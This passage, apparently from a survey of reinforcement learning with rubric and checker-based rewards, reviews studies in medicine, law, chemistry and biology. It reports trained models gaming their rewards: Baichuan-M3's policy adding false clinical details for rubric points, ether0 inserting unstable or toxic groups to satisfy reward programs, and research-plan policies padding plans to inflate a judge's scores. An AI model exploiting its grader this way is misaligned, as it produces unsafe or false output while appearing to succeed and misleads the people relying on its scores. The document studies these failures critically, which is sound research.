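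Baichuan also found that judge models misapplied criteria that described mistakes. When the prompt asked whether a response conformed to such a criterion, the model often graded whether the response was good instead of whether it contained the mistake. The company wrote separate grading instructions for desired and undesired behavior. The same confusion may help explain why penalties lowered RubricHub's medical score.

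Responses still tended to cover everything, so Baichuan added a bonus of 4/√n, where n is the response's length in tokens. A 400-token response gets 0.2 and a 1,600-token response gets 0.1. The bonus applies only when the group's rubric scores are high enough and the response does well within its group, so that short, poor answers don't receive it.

In the third stage, the policy talked to simulated patients. Each had a medical history from a de-identified record, a personality and a social background. For example, a patient with little money might resist an expensive treatment. Simulated patients tended to contradict their own histories or volunteer details the doctor hadn't asked about, which made the consultation too easy, so one component of the simulator checked their replies against the record.

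The training program took a fragment of each conversation, had the rubric writer produce criteria for it, and used them to reward the policy's next reply. This teaches the policy to choose a good next question, but not necessarily to plan a whole consultation, which Baichuan left to later work.

M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. GPT-5 scored 46.2, and Baichuan says no other model had passed 32.

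### Checking facts as well as criteria

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) is more critical of M2's method. It reports that once the policy met the common criteria, further training pushed it to add rarer clinical details for the remaining points, and some of these details were false. The policy also became wordy and relied on defensive templates. Some of M2's HealthBench score may therefore reflect added material rather than better advice, much as in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

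According to Baichuan, the problem with rubrics written from the question alone is that a policy can learn their predictable structure. For M3, Baichuan also uses a model to find defects in high-scoring responses and draft new criteria, which human experts review. It applies a criterion only if the policy often violates it, and drops the criterion once violations have almost disappeared. The policy could then return to the old habit, as it could with DR Tulu's evolving rubrics.

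The larger change is a fact-checker that runs during training. One model splits each response into claims. Another searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. Thousands of searches per step would be too slow, so the system stores earlier verdicts and reuses them for claims that are identical or similar in meaning. This eliminates about 85% of the searches, but the system sometimes treats claims that differ only in a dose as the same, even though that difference can be fatal.

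If training penalizes the share of claims that are false, a model can reduce the penalty by adding trivial true claims. Adding ten of them to a response with two false claims out of ten cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%. Baichuan therefore merges claims that mean the same thing and weights each remaining claim by how closely it resembles a sentence in the response. The company says this concentrates the penalty on core errors. That seems doubtful, because trivial claims, like important ones, will closely resemble the sentences they came from.

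The rubric score and the fact-check are then combined as

R = rubric score − λ · (weighted share of claims refuted or uncertain)

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (rubric score − 0.85) / 0.2))

The penalty is almost zero when the rubric score is below 0.75 and almost full when it is above 0.95. Baichuan argues that an early penalty would teach the policy to write short, overly cautious answers before it had learned to reason. With this design, a mediocre response loses almost nothing for inaccurate claims. The answer that left out the ambulance for the man with chest pain scored 0.74 on its rubric, so it would lose less than 0.001 if a fifth of its weighted claims were false.

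The formula can also give a lower reward to a response that meets more criteria. Suppose a fifth of the weighted claims fail the check in two responses to the same prompt. A rubric score of 0.80 then earns a reward of 0.78, while a score of 0.95 earns only 0.75. A policy that can't reduce its errors would therefore earn more by meeting fewer criteria. That might be the right incentive if the extra criteria lead it to invent details, but not if they cover essentials such as the ambulance.

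M3 also trains on longer consultations, where a single reward for the whole conversation doesn't identify which questions were unhelpful. For each faulty exchange, M3 multiplies the reward by a penalty factor, then compares the result with the group's average before penalties. Suppose a consultation earns 0.80 in a group with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its normal exchanges get an advantage of 1. An exchange that repeats an earlier question, with a factor of 0.1, gets (0.08 − 0.70) / 0.10, or −6.2. The policy can learn to avoid the repetition while keeping the rest of the consultation.

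M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, almost ten points above M2. Baichuan calls this the best result to date and ranks it above GPT-5.2, although the M2 paper had listed 46.2 for the original GPT-5. The two papers may have tested models under different conditions, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Outscoring physicians in a simulation

Baichuan also compared M3 with attending physicians who had at least five years of clinical experience. Its benchmark, ScanBench, has 303 cases, each with a list of about 29 things the doctor should find out. The doctor or model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 above the physicians. On the part covering warning signs and serious risks, it scored 75.8 and the physicians 40.1.

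These margins probably overstate M3's advantage. The company that trained M3 also built the test, and it used simulated patients and checklists for both. GPT-4.1 counted how many checklist items came up, which favors a model that asks about everything over a physician who has learned to stop once the diagnosis is clear. Long interviews would also be a drawback in a busy clinic, but the checklist doesn't account for length. Still, missing a warning sign by stopping too early is a real mistake, and a model that reliably asks about it could be useful.

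The physicians here competed against the model rather than grading it. A more convincing test would have physicians rate consultations without knowing whether a doctor, the trained model or its untrained version had conducted them. Those ratings would still measure only professional approval, so a trial with real patients would be needed to show whether they fared better.

### Why exam scores don't settle the matter

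An exam question supplies the facts that a doctor would have to find. One MedQA question describes a woman with burning urination who is 22 weeks pregnant and has no fever or tenderness over her kidneys. The candidate only has to choose the antibiotic. In a consultation, she might mention only the burning, and a doctor who didn't ask about pregnancy could prescribe a drug that harms the baby. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions don't represent the complexity of conversations or clinical reports.

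RubricHub's model matched GPT-5 on HealthBench, which is graded by rubric, but did far worse than GPT-5 on multiple-choice science questions. So a high rubric score doesn't imply a high exam score, and there is little reason to expect the reverse. Researchers could measure how exam training affects consultations by training a model on exam questions alone and having physicians grade its consultations before and after.

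### Patient outcomes as an answer key

Hospital records can also serve as an answer key, because they show what happened to each patient. In *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. They train one model to write hypothetical variations of a case, such as one in which severe acidosis has a reversible cause instead of reflecting continuing shock. A second model, which they leave unchanged, reads the variation and reconsiders the original case. In the acidosis example, it lowered its estimate of the risk of death from 85% to 14%, and the patient survived.

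During training, the first model is rewarded more when the second corrects a mistake or keeps a right answer, and penalized when the second abandons a right answer. With about 3,000 training examples, Han and colleagues brought the second model, which was left unchanged, close to the accuracy of a model fine-tuned directly on 41,886 cases.

Patient records are a reliable way to check a model's predictions of outcomes, but they don't show what would have happened under a different treatment. A very sick patient who survived because of excellent care counts as a survivor, so a model can predict outcomes well without learning which treatment to recommend.

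### What a program can check in law

Court decisions have the same limitation. A program can compare a predicted charge, statute or winner with the published judgment. Given a good database, it can also check whether a cited case exists, whether a quotation appears in it, and whether a higher court has overruled it. Invented citations are therefore one of the easier legal errors to penalize.

Checking whether a precedent fits is much harder. Suppose the tenant with the broken heating, who only telephoned the landlord, finds a case in which a court let another tenant withhold rent after sending written notice. The precedent helps if the court cared that the landlord knew about the problem, but perhaps not if the statute required written notice. A lawyer has to work out why the notice mattered, and two competent lawyers might disagree.

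Rewarding a policy for predicting the winner would teach it little about legal reasoning. If landlords win 70% of the decided cases in the training set, a policy that always predicts that the landlord will win gets an average reward of 0.70 without reading the facts. The facts may also reveal the result, because judges usually write them up after reaching a decision. Parties often settle when the outcome is obvious, so decided cases are unrepresentative of the disputes that lawyers advise on.

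The deeper problem is that predicting a case's outcome is a different task from arguing for one. A good brief for the losing side can cite the best available precedent, note that precedent's weakness and still fail because the law favors the other party. A reward based on which side won would give that brief no credit and give full credit to a careless brief for the winner.

Exam questions avoid some of these problems, but the gains have been small. When Ma and colleagues trained with a model-based verifier, law scores rose by only about three points, far less than physics scores, possibly because many legal questions depend on knowing a particular rule. M2's first stage also improved scores on knowledge questions less than on diagnostic reasoning. Su and colleagues included law in their training questions, but their overall score combined it with dozens of other subjects.

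PRBench, a 2025 benchmark with rubrics written by law and finance professionals, is closer to what lawyers do. A rubric for the tenant's memorandum could require the right statute, the notice period and a warning about eviction, but leave the choice of argument open. PRBench tests finished models, so a good score wouldn't show that reinforcement learning produced it. Developers who trained on its rubrics would need other lawyers, or at least other criteria, to test the result.

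### Agreement among experts

Medicine seems better suited to this training than law because its standards are more widely shared. In one HealthBench question, a junior doctor asks about a pregnant patient with diabetes whose fasting glucose is near 105 even though she already takes 16 units of insulin. The American guideline is to strengthen treatment above 95, and a rubric can include that threshold. It is less clear whether to go straight to 20 units, as the doctor suggests, because that depends on the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. M2's answer was to increase the dose cautiously and monitor her closely.

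A legal rubric has to specify much more than a medical one. The answer to the tenant's question depends on the jurisdiction and the date, whereas a heart attack is the same disease everywhere. The rubric also has to specify whom the memorandum is for, because the landlord's lawyer and the tenant's lawyer may agree on the statute and the deadline but rightly emphasize the facts that help their own clients.

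How often experts agree with each other limits what a grader's accuracy can mean. If two lawyers independently grade the same memoranda and agree on 80% of the criteria, a grader that matches one of them 80% of the time does as well as a second lawyer would. Training it further to match that lawyer would mostly teach it one person's preferences. M2's 92.7% figure can't serve as this benchmark for medicine because it compares a model's rubrics with the experts' rubrics, not one expert with another.

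## What has it achieved in the natural sciences?

Chemists who disagree about a reaction can run it and see who is right, which makes an experiment a better check than expert opinion. But experiments are slow, and each training step needs hundreds or thousands of judgments, so researchers have mostly trained scientific models on faster rewards. These come from stored answers, software that calculates chemical properties, learned simulators, or a judge with a rubric.

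### Questions with stored answers

*MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) extracted about 650,000 questions with known answers from 12,000 university textbooks, then added selections from two other collections to reach 1.25 million examples. It trained models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so its results show what models can learn from a large set of science questions, but not what reinforcement learning would add.

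The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on different data. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice tests, while SciBench answers are calculated numbers, usually with units.

| Training data | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's official instruct version | 56.2 | 31.3 | 43.0 |
| Nemotron-Science | 62.9 | 29.3 | 23.4 |
| Textbook questions only | 55.5 | 34.3 | 44.1 |
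| MegaScience | 59.2 | 36.4 | 48.8 |

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the rise from 31.3% to 36.4% amounts to ten more correct answers. The gain on SciBench is better evidence of reasoning, because the model has to produce a number and can't guess from a list of options. Some of that gain may still come from stating units correctly.

The format of the training questions can strongly affect benchmark results. Fan and colleagues attribute Nemotron-Science's high MMLU-Pro score to training on multiple-choice questions. That training did not improve calculation, so testing only on MMLU-Pro would have made the model look like the best of the four at science.

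Models may also score highly by recalling benchmark questions from their training data. Fan and colleagues used a language model to look for reworded benchmark questions, and removed 164,000 suspected matches from Nemotron-Science and 66,000 from another collection. The datasets' creators had searched only for shared word sequences. Removing the matches changed average scores by less than a point, so leaked questions explain little of the difference between these datasets.

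Reinforcement learning can also use stored answers. *OwkinZero* (2025) applied RLVR to more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs on drug discovery topics, such as whether a protein is a promising drug target. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) took its questions from a forum where scientists discuss the gene-editing method CRISPR. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) found that when the answer is a formula, a verifier may have to reason about whether two expressions are equivalent.

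*Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combines rubrics with an explicit check of the answer. Its four-billion-parameter model scored 63.2 on GPQA-Diamond but 32.4 on GPQA-general, apparently an open-ended version of the test. If so, much of the first score depends on having options to choose from. The 7% relative gain on GPQA-Diamond that Gunjal and colleagues got from rubrics may also depend on the multiple-choice format.

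*How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) indicates more clearly what reinforcement learning adds. It studied language models combined with models of DNA, RNA and proteins. SFT improved performance on tasks like those in the training data but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning then recovered performance on the unfamiliar tasks, provided earlier training had taught the model to connect biological data with language. Memorized answers wouldn't produce that recovery, but it is less impressive than gaining a new ability because the model was regaining one it had lost.

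### Molecules that software can test

Many chemistry problems have no single right answer, but software can test whatever answer the policy gives. This is practical because a short string can describe a molecule. In SMILES notation, for example, ethanol is CCO.

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025), Narayanan, Bou and colleagues used such tests to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model from the research organization FutureHouse. It reasons in English and answers with a molecule or a reaction. The researchers assembled 640,730 problems of 18 kinds, and nearly all the rewards were 1 or 0.

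In one kind of problem, the policy must change a molecule's solubility, for example by making it ten times more soluble in water while keeping its core structure. The reward program first checks that the answer is a valid molecule with the required structure. KDESol, a learned model, then predicts its solubility. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the prediction reaches the target and the molecule looks plausible.

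Another task is to work out how to make a given molecule in one step. The program looks up every proposed ingredient in catalogs of chemicals for sale. It then enters the ingredients into the Molecular Transformer, a model that predicts the products of reactions, and gives a reward of 1 if the predicted product is the requested molecule.

Neither reward involves measuring solubility or running the reaction, so both can be wrong. On a separate set of test reactions, the Molecular Transformer predicted the right product only 64.1% of the time. It is probably more accurate on the synthesis problems, because the researchers built those from well-established reaction types. But a policy could still earn rewards for recipes that the Molecular Transformer wrongly predicts will work.

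The policy found some loopholes. It inserted peroxides, which are often unstable, to reach a required number of oxygen atoms, and hydrazines, many of which are toxic, to raise predicted solubility. Handwritten rules, learned models and a standard score for drug-likeness did not prevent this, so the researchers required every ring in the answer, and every atom's surroundings within two bonds, to appear in a database of known molecules.

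This check stopped the strangest answers, but it also rejects any molecule with a new kind of ring, even though a chemist might want one. The policy also began to overuse nitro groups, which are common in real molecules but undesirable in drugs. For the last 50 training steps, Narayanan and colleagues therefore gave a bonus to correct answers without these groups.

### What ether0 learned

On problems with open answers, Ether0 outscored every other model in the comparison, including general models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also beat four chemistry experts, who could draw molecules but not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1, which scored 52.2%. All the competing models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

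The test used the same reward functions as training, so if ether0 learned to exploit an error in KDESol, its solubility score would rise in both. Reaction prediction is a fairer test because the answers come from recorded experiments. Ether0 reached 70% on this task after training on 46,000 examples, while the Molecular Transformer needed nearly 480,000 reactions to reach 64.1%. When the researchers retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's smaller dataset, it stayed below 30%. This comparison overstates ether0's data efficiency, since ether0 started from a language model that had presumably been trained on a great deal of chemistry text.

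Ether0 used computing power less efficiently. The researchers trained seven specialist models, used SFT to combine their skills in one model, and ran a final stage of reinforcement learning on 384 H100 processors for four days. At times, up to 90% of GRPO groups gave no training signal because all their rollouts had the same reward. The researchers reduced this waste by saving questions that had recently produced both right and wrong answers, and reusing them until the policy always succeeded or always failed.

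To test whether the chain of thought helped, ether0's developers trained another model on the same data with the reasoning removed. The reasoning model did much better at constructing molecules with a given formula or given functional groups, which is good evidence of better reasoning because these tasks require counting atoms and checking constraints. It had a smaller advantage in translating chemical names and predicting reactions. It had no clear advantage in changing a molecule's solubility or completing partial molecules, so ether0 probably learned which edits tend to work without needing to reason about them.

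The written reasoning also got worse as accuracy rose. It began to include invented chemicals and Arabic characters, and when the researchers filtered out the Arabic, Cyrillic appeared instead. Solubility editing was among the tasks where the reasoning declined most. The decline makes sense if the reward depends only on the final molecule and the reasoning contributes little to producing it.

### A simulator as the grader

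Chemists can count a molecule's atoms, but biologists have no comparable way to calculate how a cell will respond to a change. They can instead train a model on past experiments and use its predictions as rewards. In *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model this way. A typical question is whether suppressing the gene AARS in a line of liver cancer cells will change the activity of another gene, ATAD2B.

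When an experiment has already answered the question, the policy's reply earns 1 if it matches the result and 0 if it doesn't. Otherwise, the reward is the probability that the simulator assigns to the reply. For example, if the simulator puts the chance of an effect at 0.6, "yes" earns 0.6 and "no" should earn 0.4.

The simulator in the main test was a small neural network, not a model of a whole cell. Istrate and colleagues trained it on three types of cell and used its predictions for a fourth to reward the policy. They checked the policy's answers against experimental results from that fourth type. The policy did about as well as one trained directly on experimental results from the first three. It detected more of the real effects and was about as good at recognizing when there was no effect.

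This reduces the need for experiments on a new type of cell, but the simulator still has to learn from experiments on other types. Suppose that suppressing one gene affects another in the first three types of cell but not in the fourth. The simulator will probably predict an effect in the fourth too, and training will then reward the policy for the wrong answer. The policy can learn this kind of mistake, because the simulator repeats it wherever the new cells differ from the old ones in the same way.

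GRPO can also discard the simulator's uncertainty. If two of four rollouts answer "yes", two answer "no", and the simulator gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. A probability of 0.99 gives the same advantages, so an uncertain prediction changes the policy as much as a confident one. Dividing every group by the same constant, as Weng and colleagues did, would preserve the difference.

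Istrate and colleagues also rewarded the policy for knowledge recorded in the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. This reward made the policy better at finding real effects but more likely to report effects that didn't exist. Training on the database first and then on experimental results worked better than the reverse, probably because the experimental results corrected some of these errors.

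False alarms matter if a laboratory follows up on the predictions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 gene pairs show an effect, and a model correctly classifies 70% of the pairs in each group, those with an effect and those without. It will flag 35 pairs with an effect and 285 without, so about eight of every nine follow-up experiments will find no effect.

Rewarding only the yes-or-no answer also leaves the reasoning unchecked. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that a flawed biological argument behind a right answer may lead scientists to waste laboratory work testing the wrong hypothesis. It proposes training a reward model to grade each step, even when experts have labeled few of them. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for biology as still in its early stages.

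### Grading research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used published papers to train models to write research plans. Such a plan has to propose suitable experiments, rule out other explanations and stay within a budget.

For each paper, a language model wrote research goals that described the problem the paper addressed without revealing its solution. It also used the full paper to write rubrics and reference plans. A second model selected the best goal from each paper and kept ten rubric criteria. The policy received only the selected goal.

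A frozen copy of the original policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, served as the judge. It could grade plans better than it could write them because it had the rubric and the reference plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or had the wrong format. A plan that met seven of ten criteria scored 0.7, or −0.3 if it was too long.

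Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model in 70% of comparisons. The next table shows how often they preferred it on particular qualities.

| Quality | Preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4% |
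| Scientifically sound | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is fairly strong evidence that the plans became both more thorough and harder to use. The experts' average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The quality of a plan was often a matter of opinion, since all three experts agreed on just 33 goals. They chose the trained model's plan for 31 of those.

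The training reward did not reflect the added complexity. The policy's own judge gave the plans steadily better scores for cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that didn't influence the reward, rated them as increasingly inefficient. From about step 120, the judge's overall scores also kept rising while Claude's did not. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100 for their main results, so the experts rated no plans from after the overall scores diverged.

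The evidence from natural science is weaker because no human experts compared those plans. Three frontier models graded plans for medical papers and for recent preprints in fields including physics and quantitative biology, and the plans' scores rose by a relative 12% to 22%. A similar panel had agreed only modestly with the experts on the machine-learning goals (Cohen's kappa of about 0.30).

A model trained only on medical goals also scored 15% higher on machine-learning goals, which recall of medical facts can't explain. The model may have learned general habits of good planning, such as checking for confounding factors, but it may also have learned a detailed style that graders score highly. When a smaller model was trained with SFT on the reference plans, it copied their style but ignored explicit requirements, and the share of criteria it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%.

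### Why experiments make poor training rewards

Carrying out the plans would show which ones work, and testing ether0's molecules would show whether KDESol was right about them, but training requires too many tests. Ether0's final stage had 434 steps, each with 768 questions and four rollouts per question, for a total of 1.33 million answers. If each laboratory test cost $100, testing every answer would cost $133 million. If each batch of results took a week, the 434 steps would take more than eight years instead of four days.

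The policy would learn nothing from most of those tests. DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of ether0's tasks, so a new policy may fail nearly all the time. With a 1% success rate and four rollouts per question, all four would fail on about 96% of questions, giving no training signal. A laboratory has to pay for each of these failures, whereas a program can discard millions of them for little money.

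A failed experiment is also ambiguous. The chemist may have used damp solvent, or one step in a sound ten-step plan may have gone wrong, and a reward of 0 doesn't distinguish these cases from a bad idea. Repeating the experiment would help, but it would add to the expense. The policy could train on other tasks while it waits for results, but by the time they arrive, it may no longer propose anything similar. Goel and colleagues add that learning by trial and error in medicine would raise ethical concerns, especially early on, when many of the plans would be flawed.

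Experiments are more useful for training when many rollouts can share one result. Ether0's reaction questions reuse old measurements in this way, and rbio1's simulator extends old measurements to new questions. But the policy may propose things nobody has measured, and the simulator is most likely to be wrong about those. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that rewards in general become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

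A laboratory could supply some of that evidence by testing a small sample of the policy's highest-scoring proposals every few weeks. A hundred molecules are too few to train a policy like ether0 directly, but enough to show whether its predicted solubilities are badly wrong, and the measurements could help correct the predictor. None of the gains described above comes from testing a trained model's new proposals this way. Rbio1 comes closest because its answers were compared with real experiments, but biologists had run those experiments before the model made its predictions.

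## Does reasoning learned on checkable tasks carry over, and can a model outgrow its grader?

If a model trained on mathematics and code also improved at medicine, law and fiction, nobody would need a separate reward for those fields. Researchers have tested this by training models on one subject and measuring their performance on others.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on solutions written by a larger model, and the other with GRPO, using a reward for the correct final answer. The GRPO copy improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while the SFT copy got worse on six of them.

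This is probably because GRPO trains a model on its own text, which changes it less. The KL divergence from the original model was much smaller after GRPO than after SFT, and the words whose use changed most included connectives such as "But" and "So".

Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics. After GRPO, the index was 79.6% for other reasoning tests and 29.3% for tests that need little reasoning. These figures can depend heavily on a single test. The score on ACPBench, a planning test, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the total relative gain in its group. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ACPBench score of 54.3% for the same untrained model. Most of the apparent gain therefore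 probably came from how Huan and colleagues prompted or scored the untrained model.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems. The table shows scores before and after GRPO in the 2025 and 2026 experiments.

| Test | Qwen, 2025 | Qwen, 2026 | Gemma, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
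| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | – | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
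| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | – | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

In the 2026 experiment, Qwen again improved at programming and science, but it got worse at following instructions, using tools and refusing harmful requests. Gemma's results often changed in the opposite direction, but it had barely improved at mathematics, so it had little improvement to carry over.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these mixed results with a model in which the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favors the strategies that solved the training problems. Suppose that on a new question the untrained policy would use algebra 50% of the time, try every case 30%, and reread the text 20%, and that mathematics training eliminates rereading. The chance of choosing the right strategy then rises from 50% to 62.5% on a question that needs algebra, but falls from 20% to zero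 on one that needs rereading. The model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning ever creates a new one.

### Subjects that need their own training data

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, 2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six areas: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one area at a time and tested them on all six.

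Mathematics, code and science scores improved substantially even when the training data came from another area. Logic, simulation and table scores improved mainly with training on the same kind of problem. Even in mathematics and code, scores improved much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

The contrast is clearest on Zebra Puzzle, where the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero, the 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematics, scored 80.8% on MATH500 and 1.0% on Zebra Puzzle. A model of the same size trained on all of Guru scored 77.3% on MATH500 and 39.4% on Zebra Puzzle.

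Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models' pretraining already included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. Training on any of four domains raised its MATH500 score by about 20 points, but its logic and puzzle scores barely changed without training on those tasks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on one domain improved results on another in nine of twelve pairings, and SQL, a database query language, was the most isolated domain.

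The choice of problems matters as much as the subject. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset at a time. Two mathematics datasets raised its MATH-500 score to similar levels, 76.2% and 77.2%. Training on the first, NuminaMath, also raised the model's average over seven tests from 44.8% to 53.1%. Training on the second, which a language model had generated, cut its GPQA-Diamond score from 31.8% to 18.7%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected format rather than lost scientific knowledge.

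Harder problems can also narrow what a model learns. In the Guru study, training only on difficult mathematics problems instead of a mixture raised the AIME 2024 score by 5.9 points but lowered the score on HumanEval, a basic programming test, by 9.2 points.

Mixing subjects is a fairly safe remedy. Training on all six Guru areas together worked about as well as training on each separately, or better. Akter and colleagues got their best results from a 2:1 mix of general questions to mathematics, but this beat mathematics alone by only 1.6 points on average. They also dropped open-ended questions whose reference answers exceeded ten words, so even their law and humanities questions were easy to check.

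Training may sometimes transfer a way of working rather than knowledge. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training the model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming tasks. Its scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 points, which the paper attributes mainly to a better way of finishing work. On one of these benchmarks, which requires software builds lasting several hours, the model went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to completing 5.

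### From mathematics to conversation

All of these tests have checkable answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts per run and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came from a program, Ma and colleagues' small verifier, or a Skywork preference model that was not given a reference answer. A language model judged the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

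| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Small verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects | Preference model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
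| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a lot, perhaps partly because the base model hadn't yet learned to reply like an assistant. But more checkable data didn't close the gap with chat training. Ma and colleagues' model, trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores, but chat training still led by a wide margin, 21.9 to 8.9 for mathematics with a program. No people rated the conversations, so the chat-trained model's lead may partly reflect the preference model favoring the same kinds of replies as both judges.

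More surprisingly, chat training improved mathematics as much as mathematics training did, except on the hardest competition problems. The share of MATH500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so better formatting doesn't explain the improvement. Since training on requests for everyday advice improved mathematics this much, it probably drew out skills the model already had.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

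*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study, further supports this explanation. According to Cheng, Hao and colleagues, it found that reasoning scores can rise significantly even when rewards are random or favor answers known to be wrong. The effect was often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

This is a serious problem for the evidence on transfer, because most of the experiments above used Qwen models. A higher mathematics score after training doesn't show that the reward contained useful information unless a run with random rewards improves less. Researchers testing a new reward should include such a run and repeat the experiment on another family of models. But meaningless rewards can't easily explain the Guru model's lead on Zebra Puzzle, or the 31-point gap on AlpacaEval between two runs that started from the same model.

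### Why finished products can't settle the question

On the GDPval benchmark, professionals compare a model's work on tasks from ordinary jobs with a human's. A higher score shows that a new version of a model does better work, but not that RLVR is responsible, because the developer may also have changed the pretraining data, the SFT examples, other rewards, the available tools and the amount of computation per answer. To isolate the effect of RLVR, the developer would have to train the same base model with and without it and have professionals compare the results.

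### Judging can be easier than writing

Open-ended tasks still need a grader, because training on checkable tasks leaves a gap in conversation and likelihood rewards did no better than SFT on long answers. If the grader is stronger than the policy, or was trained to imitate a stronger judge, the policy can learn things from the grades that it didn't already know. It is less obvious how a model could learn from its own grades.

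The usual answer is the generation-verification gap. People can often recognize a good story that they couldn't have written, and a model may be able to do the same. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define the gap as

gap = average quality of the response the model picks from N attempts − average quality of a single attempt

If a model's stories average 50 points out of 100 and the ones it picks from groups of eight average 58, the gap is 8 points. Training on those picks can make better stories more common. If the model picks no better than chance, the gap is zero and its grades provide no useful training signal.

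Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models choose their own best stories by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of attempts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. This shows that the small models' choices agree somewhat with GPT-5.2's, but GPT-5.2's choices may not reflect how good the stories are.

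### Can self-grading do more than sharpen?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarize a theoretical argument that self-grading can only "sharpen" a model. It can make good answers that the model already sometimes produces more likely, but it adds no new information. By this argument, performance can't rise above the model's coverage, the share of problems it could solve with many attempts.

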